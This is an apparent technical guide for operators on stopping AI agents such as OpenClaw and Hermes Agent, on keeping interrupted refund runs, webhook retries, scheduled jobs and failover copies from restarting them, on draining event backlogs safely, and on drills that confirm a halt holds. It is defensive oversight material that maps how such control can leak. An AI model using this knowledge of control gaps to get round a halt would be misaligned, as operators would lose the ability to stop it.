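An earlier edition of the OpenClaw guide described recovery as always on, with nothing to configure. Operators can now limit it with `OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_RESTART_RESUME_SCOPE`, an environment variable that OpenClaw reads when it starts. The value can be any label. OpenClaw records the current label with each run and does not resume that run if it later starts with a different label.

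For the refund agent, this could work as follows:

1. The operators set the token to `refunds-1` and start OpenClaw. Each run it accepts carries that token.
2. On Friday at 18:00 they shut it down. One run is partway through a refund, and two more messages from the same customer are waiting behind it. OpenClaw writes a marker with the token `refunds-1` and aborts the run.
3. At 18:05 they change the token in the service's stored settings to `refunds-2`.
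4. On Monday at 09:00 the engineer restarts every service. OpenClaw starts with `refunds-2`, finds the marker from `refunds-1` and clears it. It ends the two waiting messages without running them, and the customer can see that the program restarted before it got to them.
5. In its startup summary, OpenClaw counts the conversation as "scope-changed", which tells the operators that it dropped work there.

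The third step does the stopping. If the operators skip it, OpenClaw starts on Monday with `refunds-1`, finds a match, and tells the agent to continue. The possible combinations are:

| Token before the stop | Token at the next start | Friday's interrupted work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | Resumes |
| None | `refunds-1` | Ends |
| `refunds-1` | `refunds-1` | Resumes |
| `refunds-1` | `refunds-2` | Ends |
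| `refunds-1` | None | Resumes |

Operators can set a token after the shutdown, even if they had never used one. OpenClaw then treats work that carries no token as belonging to another scope and doesn't resume it. If they delete the token, OpenClaw goes back to resuming everything.

The new token has to be in force when the program next starts, whoever starts it. If the engineer's update reinstalls the service's settings from a shared file that still contains `refunds-1`, the update undoes the change. On a Mac, editing the service file isn't enough, because the system keeps using the copy it has loaded until someone replaces the service. OpenClaw gives that warning about shutdown deadlines, but it should also apply to a token stored in the same file.

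OpenClaw's example is one token per deployment. This would end old work at every update, including planned updates after which customers would want the agent to continue. A restart without an update would keep the token and resume the work. For halting an agent, it makes more sense to keep the same token through normal updates and crashes and change it as part of each deliberate stop.

Changing the token discards the interrupted work. OpenClaw keeps the transcripts, but it has cleared the marker and ended the waiting messages, so setting the token back to `refunds-1` on Tuesday shouldn't revive them. If the operators want staff to follow up on the interrupted conversations, they should copy the list of them before the restart.

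A new token also doesn't affect new input. After Monday's restart, OpenClaw will accept a webhook that arrives at 09:01 and start a run, so the receiver still needs an approved restart time. The token rules cover interrupted runs and waiting messages but not scheduled jobs, which the operators must turn off separately.

### How Hermes Agent holds interrupted runs

Hermes stores each accepted input in a queue for its conversation. If the program dies while the agent is working on an input, Hermes marks that input "unknown" the next time it starts. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* explains that this is because Hermes can't prove which of the run's actions took effect. Hermes therefore doesn't replay the input or run anything queued behind it in the same conversation.

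The block lasts until someone acknowledges the loss. The desktop app shows the entry as "Turn lost during restart" with a Discard button, and the command line equivalent is `/discard`. Hermes then records the run as interrupted and moves on to the next input. It leaves the lost request in the transcript so the customer or a staff member can resend it.

A program that makes this acknowledgement has to identify the conversation, the input and the run's generation, a number that distinguishes one execution from another. Hermes accepts the acknowledgement only if that number matches the one recorded on the unknown entry. Suppose two employees have the list of lost runs open. The first discards an entry, and the next message in that conversation starts to run. The second employee, whose screen is out of date, then tries to discard the same entry. Hermes rejects the request as stale, so it can't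 affect whatever is running. The check confirms which run the employee meant, but not that anyone has looked up whether the refund went through.

Discarding an entry also starts the next request waiting behind the lost run. If three refund requests are waiting, the first begins as soon as an employee clicks "Discard". During a stop, someone tidying up might click it, thinking it ends the whole conversation, and restart the agent.

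Without asking anyone, Hermes recovers inputs that had not yet started. At startup, it reconnects to the messaging services, checks that each sender still has permission, and runs the waiting inputs. If the connection or permission is missing, it leaves the input in the queue, where a later start can recover it.

Hermes gives each webhook event its own conversation, so holding one run doesn't block the others. Suppose two refund runs are in progress when the system stops on Friday at 18:00, and ten accepted requests haven't started. When Hermes restarts on Monday, it blocks the two runs, but all ten requests can run because no held run is ahead of them in their conversations. Holding unknown runs protects against repeating an action, but keeping the whole system stopped requires a separate control.

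Nous Research's *CLI Commands Reference* for Hermes describes `hermes pause` as a global emergency stop that keeps new agent turns and scheduled jobs from starting until someone runs `hermes resume`. The command never kills work in progress, so operators would have to let current runs finish or interrupt them separately. They would also have to confirm that the pause is still in force after a restart.

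Shutting Hermes down without pausing it first can start a new run. On routes that operators have set to group rapid events about the same order, Hermes waits until 30 seconds pass without a new event by default, or at most five minutes, before it starts one run for the group. Nous Research notes that `hermes gateway stop` sends any waiting group to the agent immediately. A forced kill loses the group because Hermes keeps it only in memory.

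Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* states that Hermes also never automatically reruns a scheduled job whose last attempt has an unknown outcome, and an interrupted job stays paused until an operator reviews it. But if a job came due while the program was off, Hermes runs it late if it missed the scheduled time by no more than half the interval between runs, with a minimum allowance of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. A daily job due on Monday at 08:00 would run shortly after the 09:00 restart, but one due at 06:00 would not. Setting a job's allowance to zero prevents late runs.

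A pause delays jobs without cancelling them. Jobs that come due during the pause run after `hermes resume`. If the shop uses a hosted scheduler, Hermes answers its requests with a 503 during the pause so that the scheduler retries them later. People can still start jobs by hand during a pause. `hermes cron cancel` stops a job's current run, but it leaves the schedule in place and can't undo what the run has already done.

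Add-ons can resume interrupted runs even when the agent program doesn't do so by default. Wilson's article promotes a Hookdeck plug-in for Hermes that keeps its own record of webhook deliveries and, when the program next starts, recovers runs that a crash interrupted. Wilson presents this as a fix for lost work. It does fix that after a crash, but after a deliberate stop it could restart runs that Hermes alone would have left for a person, so operators need to turn it off too.

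### A refund sent but not recorded

Suppose the agent asks the payment company to refund $80 of a $200 order just before 18:00 on Friday. The company issues the refund, but the agent program stops before it stores the reply. The agent's records now show a request with no result, just as they would if the request had never left the machine.

| | OpenClaw, token unchanged or not set | OpenClaw, new token | Hermes Agent |
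| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the refund went through | The agent may pay again if its check misses the refund | The old run doesn't pay again | The old run doesn't pay again |
| If it didn't | The agent can pay it on Monday | The customer stays unpaid until someone follows up | The customer stays unpaid until someone follows up |
| Messages waiting in that conversation | They run | They end, with a notice to the sender | They wait for a discard |
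| Work for staff | None, unless the agent makes a mistake | Find the dropped conversations and check each one | Check and discard each lost run |

Payment companies generally don't allow refunds that add up to more than the original payment, so a second full refund would normally fail. But a second $80 refund on a $200 order could succeed, as could a repeated bank transfer or store credit.

After an ordinary crash, resuming may well be the better choice. Suppose half of the interrupted refunds had already gone through and the agent overlooks an existing refund one time in 20. Resuming costs an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × $80 = $2 per interrupted run. If a staff member paid $30 an hour needs ten minutes to check each case, holding costs $5 per run, and customers wait longer. With these figures, holding is cheaper only if the agent overlooks more than one existing refund in eight.

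Those figures are invented, and a deliberate stop casts doubt on the error rate in particular. If the operators halted the agent because it was issuing wrong refunds, they have little reason to trust it to work out which refunds it has already made. OpenClaw's default is reasonable after a crash but a poor fit for that kind of stop, so it is useful to have a way to distinguish the two.

Hermes avoids an automatic second payment, but a customer can still cause one without doing anything wrong. When a customer writes through Telegram or a similar service, Hermes replies that the conversation is on hold and that `/reset` will start a new one. If the customer resets and asks again for the $80, the transcript of the first attempt stays in the old conversation, where the agent can't see it. Unless the agent checks the payment company's records, it may pay a second time without an operator's approval.

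A hold also works only if someone is assigned to review unknown runs. Otherwise, the cautious design leaves people unpaid, and later messages in the same conversation join the queue without further notice. The problem is easier to miss with a new OpenClaw token, because no blocked queue remains and staff see only a count in the startup summary.

With either program, staff should check the payment company's records to see whether the refund went through before they discard the entry or answer the customer. Developers can reduce the risk of a duplicate refund by having the agent's refund tool create a unique key for each refund, save it before the first attempt and send it again with any later attempt. A payment company that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't pay twice. It may delete keys after a while, so developers need to check that it keeps them for longer than the stop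 could last.

### Pausing and cancelling in Temporal

Both agent programs determine at startup what to do with old work. Temporal, a system for long-running business processes, lets operators make that choice when they stop it. It is a durable execution system, which means it records each step of a process, called a workflow, so that the workflow can continue after a failure. In Temporal, activities are the steps that act on the outside world, such as issuing a refund.

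Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two ways operators can end a workflow. Cancellation sends a request to the workflow's code, which can undo earlier steps and notify other systems before the workflow closes. Termination closes the workflow immediately, without running any cleanup.

Pausing a workflow keeps it for later. According to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, a paused workflow starts no new steps or retries until someone unpauses it. Temporal records who paused it and why, so Monday's engineer would have known about the stop. The pause is part of the workflow's stored state, so restarting the shop's own machine shouldn't lift it.

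While a workflow is paused, Temporal still accepts and stores incoming messages, called signals, and the workflow's timers keep running. When someone unpauses the workflow, its code handles every signal and expired timer from the weekend, and pending retries can go ahead. The overall time limits also keep running, so a workflow with a 48-hour limit would time out during a 63-hour stop.

A refund already in progress when the operators pause the workflow can still complete, and Temporal does not show when all such activities have finished. Temporal's *Activity Operations* describes a separate pause for a single activity. This pause stops retries, but it interrupts an attempt in progress only if the activity sends heartbeats, regular signals that it is still working.

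If operators request cancellation of a paused workflow, Temporal records the request but doesn't act on it until someone unpauses the workflow. Suppose they pause a refund workflow and then decide to abandon it. To cancel it, they must first let it run, which also allows its stored signals and retries to proceed. It isn't safe to assume that the cancellation will always take effect first. Termination works during a pause, so it is the safer way to abandon the workflow, provided that somebody then does the cleanup by hand.

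Temporal handles the unrecorded $80 differently from both agent programs. If the activity times out with no result and its retry settings allow another attempt, unpausing lets the activity's code run again. No language model reviews the situation first, and there is no pending entry to discard. Whether the customer gets a second $80 depends on whether the developers gave the activity a unique key or a check of the payment records.

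Other durable-execution systems also distinguish cancelling a run from pausing it. Restate's *a remote control for your agents* explains that cancelling an execution leaves it in a final failed state, while a paused one can continue later. Hatchet lets operators pause all future runs of a workflow, but its *Pausing Workflows* warns that events still create runs during the pause. These runs stay queued until someone unpauses the workflow or they expire.

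Temporal's pause is narrower, since it applies to one running workflow at a time and doesn't pause that workflow's children. It doesn't stop schedules either, and a new refund webhook could start another, unpaused workflow. A shop with 40 refunds in progress would have to pause 40 workflows and separately block whatever starts new ones. Operators also have to enable the feature before they can use it, ideally well before they need to stop anything.

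## Working through a backlog that has to be kept

Holding old events keeps them from starting agent runs, but some, such as a customer's cancellation or a bank's dispute notice, still have to be handled. Operators can't delete these, and sending hundreds of them at once to an agent that has just restarted would be rash. Operators can instead sort the backlog, take out everything that doesn't need an agent, and release the rest slowly enough to halt again if something goes wrong.

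### Events that the shop can't drop

Suppose the example shop also sells a monthly membership through Stripe. Stripe's *Using webhooks with subscriptions* describes how such a business should handle each event. When a membership ends, the shop should remove the customer's access. When a bank disputes a charge, the shop has to decide whether to submit evidence. A card issuer's fraud warning typically arrives before a formal dispute, so it is much less useful if the shop leaves it in storage for days.

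Some events are legal requests. Shopify's *Privacy law compliance* requires every app in the Shopify App Store to accept webhooks that ask for a customer's stored data or for its deletion. The developer must complete each request within 30 days of receiving it, unless the law requires the developer to keep the data. If a request waits two weeks in a holding store, the developer has only 16 days left to complete it. A person should decide whether the legal exception applies.

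Acknowledging an event can trigger other actions. Stripe creates each membership invoice as a draft and sends an event announcing it. One hour after all listening endpoints have acknowledged that event, Stripe attempts to collect the payment. The shop can edit the invoice only while it is a draft. If the agent normally adds a discount during that hour, a holding program that acknowledges the event on Saturday by returning 200 lets Stripe charge the full price an hour later. Operators should look for events like this before they need to stop the agent.

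### Sorting the list

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Export every held or undelivered event to a place the agent can't read, with its ID, type, creation time and the customer or order it concerns.
2. Group the events by customer, so that a request and its cancellation stay together.
3. Block any order that a customer has cancelled, before anything else happens to it.
4. Assign each group one of the four treatments in the table below.
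5. Release the agent's share in small batches, and check each batch before opening the next.
6. Confirm at the end that every ID in the export has a recorded outcome.

| Treatment | Which events | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard | Those that nobody can usefully act on any more | A notice that a membership will soon renew, when it has already renewed |
| Settle from current state | Those that only report a change the shop can look up | Five changes to one customer's details |
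| Give to a person | Disputes, legal requests, conflicting requests, and cases the agent handled shortly before the stop | A request to delete the records of a customer with an open dispute |
| Release to the agent | Routine requests that are still open and involve little money | A question about a delivery date |

Grouping events matters because handling them one at a time can give the wrong result. Suppose a customer cancels a membership on Saturday and buys a new one on Sunday. If a program handles Sunday's payment before Saturday's cancellation, it locks out a paying customer. Checking the customer's current memberships gives the right answer regardless of the order in which the events are handled.

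Stripe's *How events work* recommends looking up the current state before acting. In a backlog this also saves work, since one lookup can settle several events about the same customer. An ordinary program can do the lookup without a language model. Stripe tells developers to check the membership's own status before extending access, rather than rely on the invoice, because a paid invoice doesn't always make a membership active.

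Simple rules on event type, amount and date can sort most of the list, and anything unrecognised should go to a person. Messages from the help desk are harder to sort because customers write them in their own words. If the operators use a language model for those, it should only be able to assign labels. They should also be wary of using the model they have just stopped for bad judgement.

### Stripe's recovery method

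If the shop's receiver was off or its endpoint disabled, some of the events for the export exist only at Stripe. Developers can fetch them by requesting Stripe's list of undelivered events, filtered by the ID of the last event that arrived, the event types the endpoint handles, and `delivery_success=false`. According to Stripe's *List all events*, one request can name up to 20 event types and return up to 100 events, so a backlog of 1,200 takes at least 12 requests. Stripe's libraries can make these requests automatically, in which case they return the events in chronological order.

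The script then works through the list:

```
for each event, oldest first:
    if its ID is marked "processing" or "processed":
        skip it
    mark its ID as "processing"
    handle the event
    mark its ID as "processed"
```

After a deliberate stop, the operators should split this between two scripts. The first only saves events to the holding store for people to sort. The second marks and handles each batch as the operators release it. If the endpoint was disabled over the weekend, the first script should leave out the `delivery_success` filter so that it lists all events since the stop.

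Stripe's automatic retries continue while the scripts run. When a retry arrives for an event that is already marked, the receiver should skip the work and return a 200, which ends the retries for that event.

Resending an event by hand doesn't stop the automatic retries, even if the receiver acknowledges the resent copy. Stripe gives no reason, but in effect the resend is an extra delivery, and the receiver still has to acknowledge one of the scheduled attempts. Suppose a dispute notice from Sunday is still undelivered on Tuesday. The script handles it at 10:15, an engineer who doesn't know that clicks "Resend" at 10:20, and an automatic retry follows at 13:00. The shop has now received the same notice three times, and only the marks keep the agent from answering it each time.

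Stripe's sample code checks for a mark and adds one in two separate steps, which leaves a small gap. If the script and an automatic retry reach the same event at the same time, both could find it unmarked and start work. Storing the event IDs in a database that rejects duplicates closes the gap.

A crash between the two marks can also leave an unfinished event off Stripe's list, because the next retry gets a 200 and Stripe records a successful delivery. So after each batch, somebody should check the shop's own records for events still marked "processing".

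Stripe doesn't support manually resending events to Amazon EventBridge, so a shop that receives them there has to use the list. GitHub's redelivery script can collect failed events if the receiver holds all old events, but operators shouldn't use it to feed an agent directly, because it doesn't sort the events or pause between requests.

### How long the backlog takes to drain

New events keep arriving while the operators drain the old ones, so only the capacity left over reduces the backlog:

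drain time = backlog ÷ (processing rate − arrival rate)

Suppose the backlog is 1,200 events, the agent handles 60 an hour, and 20 new ones arrive each hour. Clearing the backlog takes 1,200 ÷ (60 − 20) = 30 hours. In that time the agent handles 1,800 events, 600 of them new.

The result changes sharply as the two rates approach each other. With the agent still handling 60 an hour:

| New events per hour | Time to drain 1,200 events |
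| --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 hours |
| 40 | 60 hours |
| 50 | 5 days |
| 55 | 10 days |
| 59 | 50 days |
| 60 | Never |

An increase from 55 to 59 new events an hour adds 40 days to the time needed to clear the backlog, though it looks trivial on a traffic graph. Above 60 an hour, the backlog grows. GitHub's webhook delay of June 15, 2026, began this way, when its processing rate fell below the rate of incoming events.

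The same formula gives a quick estimate from the length of a stop. If spare capacity is expressed as a multiple of normal traffic, the drain time is the length of the stop divided by that multiple. In the example, 1,200 events are 60 hours of arrivals and the agent's spare capacity is twice normal traffic, so the drain takes 30 hours. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, an Amazon engineer's article in the Amazon Builders' Library, points out that recovering from a one-hour outage takes double the normal capacity for another hour.

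Staff capacity needs a separate calculation. Suppose one employee can settle six difficult cases an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour day. If customers send two such cases an hour around the clock, 48 new ones arrive each day, and the employee has no time left for the backlog.

### What limits the rate

Running enough copies of the agent to double its rate to 120 events an hour cuts the time to clear the backlog from 30 hours to 12, because spare capacity rises from 40 events an hour to 100. But the shop then spends on its language model twice as fast, and a fault does twice as much damage before anyone notices. If each event leads to an $80 refund and staff need an hour to spot a mistake, the agent could wrongly pay out $9,600 instead of $4,800.

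Sorting is a better way to save time. If the operators can discard or settle 900 of the 1,200 events without the agent and the other figures stay the same, the remaining 300 take seven and a half hours. At $0.50 per agent run, the model costs $150 for the backlog instead of $600. Running the agent faster wouldn't reduce that cost.

Other companies' systems also limit how fast the agent can work through the backlog. The agent calls the payment company, the help desk and the model provider for each event, and all three may restrict how many requests they accept. Amazon's article warns that services a program depends on may not be ready for the extra load, which can prolong the recovery. Some services are already busy with other agents. GitHub, for example, attributes much of its rapid traffic growth in 2026 to AI-assisted development.

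Trying to process too much of a backlog at once can stop progress altogether. On October 20, 2025, an internal system at Amazon Web Services had to renew its connections to a very large number of servers after an outage. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the work took so long that it timed out before it finished, and the system queued it again. The system made no progress from 2:25 a.m. Pacific time until engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted machines to clear their queues. By 5:28 it had renewed every connection.

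An agent can get into the same state. If the payment company responds slowly and the agent's runs time out, their events go back in the queue, and the shop pays for the model's work again on each retry. The processing rate in the formula should therefore count only finished events. If that rate falls when the operators release events faster, they should release them more slowly.

### GitHub's outage of October 2018

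GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* describes in detail a large backlog that GitHub created on purpose. On October 21, 2018, at 22:52 UTC, maintenance work disconnected GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast from its network hub for 43 seconds. Software automatically moved the databases' leading role to the West Coast. Each coast then held some recent data that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

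At 23:19, GitHub paused webhook delivery and builds of GitHub Pages sites, the websites it hosts for users. The background jobs behind these features were writing to the databases, and GitHub chose to protect users' data even though this would make the outage longer. Engineers then restored databases from backups and waited for the copies to catch up.

By 16:45 the next day, GitHub was processing a backlog of more than five million webhook events and 80,000 page builds. It had to weigh a quick recovery against the load on its own systems and the risk of flooding other companies with notifications. GitHub kept its public status as degraded until it finished the backlog at 23:03.

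Clearing five million events in 22,680 seconds means the backlog shrank by about 220 events a second. The five million had built up over nearly 17 and a half hours, or about 80 a second. If new events kept arriving at that rate while GitHub cleared the backlog, it was processing about 300 a second, nearly four times its incoming traffic. The true figures were probably somewhat higher, since the backlog was over five million and the 22,680 seconds included an interruption.

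A time limit caused that interruption. GitHub's system was set to drop webhooks that had waited too long, and when processing resumed, it dropped about 200,000, or 4% of the backlog. Engineers noticed, paused processing again and raised the limit. At 220 events a second, processing 200,000 takes about 15 minutes, so a forgotten setting can delete many events before anyone reacts.

The events had looked safe in the queue all night because the limit took effect only when the system tried to process them. Operators should check every time limit between the store and the agent before releasing any events. Limits should also depend on the type of event. A delivery update might expire after a day, while a cancellation should never expire and a dispute should go to a person before its deadline. An expired event should leave a record that someone can read.

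Raising the limit suited most of GitHub's users, who wanted their webhooks. For someone who had stopped an agent that weekend, it meant that GitHub could deliver events for the first time almost a day after they occurred, a much longer delay than the 4.5 hours of August 2023. A sender can't choose an expiry that suits every receiver, so the receiver still needs to check each event's age itself.

GitHub's public estimates of the repair time were also wrong. At 06:51 it expected the database copies to catch up within two hours, assuming steady progress. Then users in Europe and the US started work and added new data. By 13:15 the copies were falling further behind, and GitHub had to add more database servers. The copies caught up by 16:24. Estimates based on how fast the webhook backlog was shrinking also missed some factors. An operator who promises customers a finishing time should calculate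 it from the busiest hours, when the arrival rate is closest to the processing rate.

### Events that can never succeed

Events that can't be processed can hold up all the others. On October 5, 2022, automated accounts created and deleted many GitHub repositories in quick succession. The jobs that built the webhooks failed because they needed data from the deleted repositories. The system kept retrying them and had no capacity left for new events. GitHub disabled the accounts, and the backlog cleared within 31 minutes of the start of the incident. GitHub then changed the system so that it no longer retries a job whose data doesn't exist.

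A similar fault slowed recovery from an outage on August 6, 2026. GitHub found that the machines that run automated jobs were receiving jobs that were no longer valid and retrying them instead of taking valid ones. Engineers had to fix this before they could drain the queues, and users had to trigger some events again because GitHub couldn't replay them automatically.

An old backlog is likely to contain events for accounts or orders that no longer exist, because staff may have closed or deleted them during the stop. If 60 of the shop's 1,200 events refer to deleted orders and the queue retries each one every hour, the retries use up the agent's whole capacity of 60 events an hour, and the backlog never drains. A simple program should check that the order exists before the event reaches the agent. If the order is gone, the event should go straight to a dead-letter queue. Events that fail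 for other reasons should get a fixed number of attempts, perhaps two, before they go there too.

### New work first or old work first

The Amazon Builders' Library article argues for handling new work first. It reports that when a backlog builds up, customers prefer to see their latest data processed immediately and older data as capacity allows. It also describes old work that finishes too late for anyone to use. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns of the same problem with requests that the client has already abandoned.

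Amazon's programs can check each message's age as they take it from the queue. They move old messages to a second queue and work on that queue only after catching up with live traffic. Some systems drop old messages if a regular full comparison of the data has already covered the same changes. During the October 2025 outage, AWS also slowed some queued work to keep capacity for requests where someone was waiting for an answer, then eased the limits and cleared the backlogs.

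In the refund example, the order makes a large difference to individual customers:

| | Oldest first | Newest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for a new request as the drain begins | 20 hours | Almost none |
| Average wait for the 600 new requests | 10 hours | Almost none |
| Average further wait for the 1,200 old events | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| Time until the last old event is finished | 20 hours | 30 hours |

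The total wait is 18,000 hours in either order because the agent does the same amount of work. Handling new work first moves the delay onto people who have already waited since the weekend. That is reasonable if many of them no longer need an answer, but hard to defend if they are all owed money. If new events arrive almost as fast as the agent can handle them, it may get through very few of the old ones.

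Handling new events first is plainly wrong for an agent when a new request depends on an old one. Suppose a customer writes on Saturday to correct a bank account number, then asks on Tuesday for a refund to "the account I gave you". An agent that handles Tuesday's message first may pay the wrong account. If a customer has events in the backlog, the shop should hold any new events about that customer until someone has settled the older ones, even if new work otherwise goes first.

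Deadlines and cancellations also justify exceptions. A dispute that the shop must answer by Wednesday should come before Tuesday's new questions, and a cancellation should come before any other work on the same order. Amazon makes an exception for its own shop, which tends to keep accepting customer orders when a backlog builds up and handles the most urgent ones first. A sensible sequence for the refund agent is therefore cancellations, then cases with deadlines, then new requests from customers who have nothing in the backlog, then everything else from oldest to newest.

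### Releasing events in batches

The age test will hold released events again because they were created before the restart. To let chosen events through without switching off the test, the operators can keep a release list of approved event IDs, each with a batch number. The code that passes events to the agent then accepts an old event only if its ID is on the list and its batch is open. Closing a batch stops any of its events that haven't yet started.

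Amazon's queue service, SQS, has a tool that moves messages from a dead-letter queue back to a working queue at a chosen rate. AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS* recommends starting with a low rate and raising it gradually while watching the destination. The tool can't filter or change messages as it moves them, so the operators have to sort them into separate queues beforehand. The tool also gives each message a new ID and queueing time. A check that relies on the queue's ID or time would treat a three-day-old refund request as new, so the shop's code should use the ID and creation time that the sender put in the event.

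The tool also moves messages far too fast for most agents. The operators set its rate in messages per second, up to 500. Even at one message per second, it would move all 1,200 events in 20 minutes, although the agent would need 20 hours to handle them. If the operators cancel the move, the messages already in the agent's queue stay there. The rate setting protects the queue from overload, but only the release list controls how quickly the agent acts.

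The first batch can be small, perhaps ten events, and staff should compare each result with the payment company's records before opening the next batch. Ten correct results aren't strong evidence that the agent is reliable. If it gets one case in 20 wrong, it has a 60% chance of handling ten correctly, but only a 5% chance of handling 60 correctly. At ten minutes a check, one employee needs ten hours to review 60 cases that the agent can process in one hour, so early in the drain, staff should release events only as fast as they can check the results.

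The operators should decide in advance what will make them halt, such as one wrong payment or a falling rate of finished events. To halt fully, they need to close the open batch, which blocks the old events, and clear the restart time, which makes the receiver hold new ones. They then have to stop the runs already in progress and keep the agent away from its queue, which may still contain new requests that the agent accepted before the halt. On August 26, 2026, GitHub had to limit incoming events under pressure, and its first limit was slightly too high to protect an overloaded database. Engineers then had to raise the flow slowly by hand while watching the load. The shop can avoid some of that trouble by testing its halt on the first ten events, while little can go wrong.

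## Testing that a stopped system stays stopped

The shop finds out whether a stop holds only when a server starts answering at the old webhook address again. In a drill, the shop recreates this in a test environment with harmless events and counts the agent runs that follow. It passes if no run starts before an operator allows it.

### Running the drill

The test environment needs the same code, queues and scheduled jobs as the live system, but its webhooks should come from Stripe's sandbox and from a test shop, test bot and test repository instead of the real senders. A one-dollar dispute from an invented customer is a suitable test event.

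1. List every subscription, every machine that has ever answered at a registered address, and every job that can request or recreate events. Include retired servers and spare copies.
2. While the agent is still working, create one event of each subscribed kind and check that each has its normal effect.
3. Follow the written stop procedure while one run is in progress and a few accepted requests are waiting. Write down the stop time.
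4. Create more events of every kind, spread over the time the system is down.
5. Restart one receiver the way an engineer who hadn't heard about the stop would, with no restart time set. Watch it for the full observation period, then shut it down.
6. Create a fresh set of events and repeat with the next receiver, until every old server and spare copy has had a turn.
7. Approve a restart, re-enable the subscriptions and create one new event of each kind. Each should have its normal effect once, while the old events stay held.

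The test includes events before the stop and after the approval to check that the system can still start runs. Without them, a system that had lost its subscriptions would pass, because it would also start no runs while stopped.

Testers have to bring receivers back online one at a time and send each one new events, because the sender stops retrying an event once a receiver acknowledges it. If a retired server and the current receiver share an address, whichever gets an event first will acknowledge it, and the other will look safe only because the event never reached it.

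Some spare copies start automatically through failover, in which a standby machine takes over when the main one stops responding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends failover management to reduce the impact of system failures. But a failover system may treat a deliberate stop as a crash, so Friday's shutdown could itself start the spare copy.

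The shop should run the whole drill twice, first with the subscriptions disabled and then with them enabled. No event reaches the receiver in the first drill, so passing it doesn't show whether the receiver's age test works. In the second, the receiver has to hold every event itself. It also helps to kill the agent program in one drill and shut it down normally in another, because OpenClaw uses different records to find interrupted work in each case.

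Counting too soon after a restart can miss resumed runs. OpenClaw reports that it is ready before the resumed runs have entered their queues, and it runs only a limited number at once. If an agent's database isn't available at startup, OpenClaw logs "resume deferred: agent database unavailable" and keeps the interrupted work eligible to resume at a later start. Work can therefore resume on the second restart even if none resumed on the first, so the tester should restart each receiver at least twice.

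The tester should also account for every event. Suppose 40 test events went out during the stop. If the holding store has 29, the senders list 7 as pending, and a dead-letter queue has 3, one is missing. It may be lost, or it may be waiting somewhere nobody has listed.

### How long to watch

The tester has to watch for longer than the longest gap between retries that could still be pending, and the length of the outage is a poor guide to that gap. Suppose the receiver is off from 18:00 to 18:20 and the tester then watches for another 20 minutes. If Svix first sent an event at 18:14, it next retries at about 18:49, nine minutes after the tester stopped watching. After the 63-hour weekend, however, watching for ten hours is enough for Svix.

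Jobs that request or recreate events have gaps too, namely the time between their runs. For the refund agent, whose receiver came back on Monday at 09:00, the limits are:

| What could still start a run | Longest gap | Watch until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopify's retries | Under 4 hours | Monday 13:00 |
| GitHub's redelivery script | 6 hours | Monday 15:00 |
| Svix's retries | 10 hours | Monday 19:00 |
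| A daily reconciliation job | 24 hours | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Telegram's stored updates | Not published, but under 24 hours | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Stripe's retries | Not published | The latest retry time that Stripe lists, or Thursday 09:00 |

For Stripe, it is safe to stop watching on Thursday, because its three days of retries for an event from just before 09:00 on Monday will have ended by then. Operators who look up the pending retries can probably stop on Tuesday. Watching for a full day also allows for late first deliveries, which Shopify warns can take that long.

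These times assume that the receiver stays up and acknowledges every event. An event that Svix first sent on Sunday at 22:00 is due for its seventh attempt on Monday at 15:35. If the receiver is restarting at that moment, the attempt fails and the eighth comes at 01:35 on Tuesday, so a watch that ended at 19:00 on Monday would miss it. The full watch period should therefore begin again after any interruption to the receiver.

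### Making the sandbox resemble the live system

Stripe's sandbox retries a failed webhook delivery only three times over a few hours, so a sandbox drill understates the live backlog. Those retries end well before a weekend is over, so a count of zero runs after a weekend's stop is little evidence that the live system would stay stopped.

Bringing the receiver back within an hour or two, while some retries are still pending, tests real retries but not old events. For those, the tester can write a small program that imitates a late retry:

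1. Take the body of a saved test event that Stripe created 60 hours ago.
2. Sign the unchanged body as Stripe would, with the current timestamp and the test endpoint's signing secret. The method that Stripe publishes is HMAC with SHA-256.
3. Send the body to the test receiver, with the timestamp and signature in the Stripe-Signature header.

The request passes the signature check and the five-minute limit, just as a live retry would, so only the age test can stop it.

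Stripe's `stripe trigger` command creates new test events on demand. Events created after the receiver is back up and a restart time is set don't test whether the receiver refuses old events. One command may also set up several objects and produce an event for more than one of them, so the tester should count event IDs rather than commands.

The shop can measure the live retry gaps, which Stripe doesn't publish, by registering a spare endpoint in its live account. The endpoint records the time of each delivery, answers with a 500 and starts no work. After three days, the log shows the gaps between deliveries of each event. The endpoint should subscribe only to a kind of event that no other process depends on, because errors on draft invoices, for example, could delay customers' bills. The shop should delete the endpoint once it has the figures.

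### What to read and what a bad value looks like

| Reading | When | Bad value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe's delivery list | During the stop | Any event marked "Delivered", unless a holding program is meant to be answering |
| Stripe's delivery list | At the end of the watch | A "Pending" event with a later retry time |
| Failed deliveries at each sender | Before the receiver returns | More failures than the operators expected, or none although test events went out |
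| Telegram's `pending_update_count` | During the stop | A sudden fall to zero, which suggests that some program has collected the messages |
| Depth of the shop's queues | Before approval | Any fall |
| Depth of dead-letter queues | Before approval | A fall, because a program is reading from them |
| The receiver's count of held events | During the watch | Zero, although the sender lists deliveries |
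| Runs resumed at startup | After each start | Any |
| The model provider's usage record | From stop to approval | Any request from the agent's account |

A delivery that succeeds during the stop is an especially useful warning because it can appear on Saturday, before anyone restarts the main receiver. It means another machine must have answered, possibly a retired server, a standby or a colleague's test copy.

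Queue depth is easy to misread. Operators need two counts, because many queue systems count waiting messages separately from those that a program has taken but not finished. If the agent takes ten refund requests just before someone kills it, the waiting count can be zero at first and rise to ten later, when the queue treats the agent as failed and makes the messages available again.

When OpenClaw refuses iMessages, it writes log lines that begin "imessage: suppressed stale inbound backlog". The running total in these lines resets to zero at each restart, so a tester who restarts the program twice has to add up the totals from each run.

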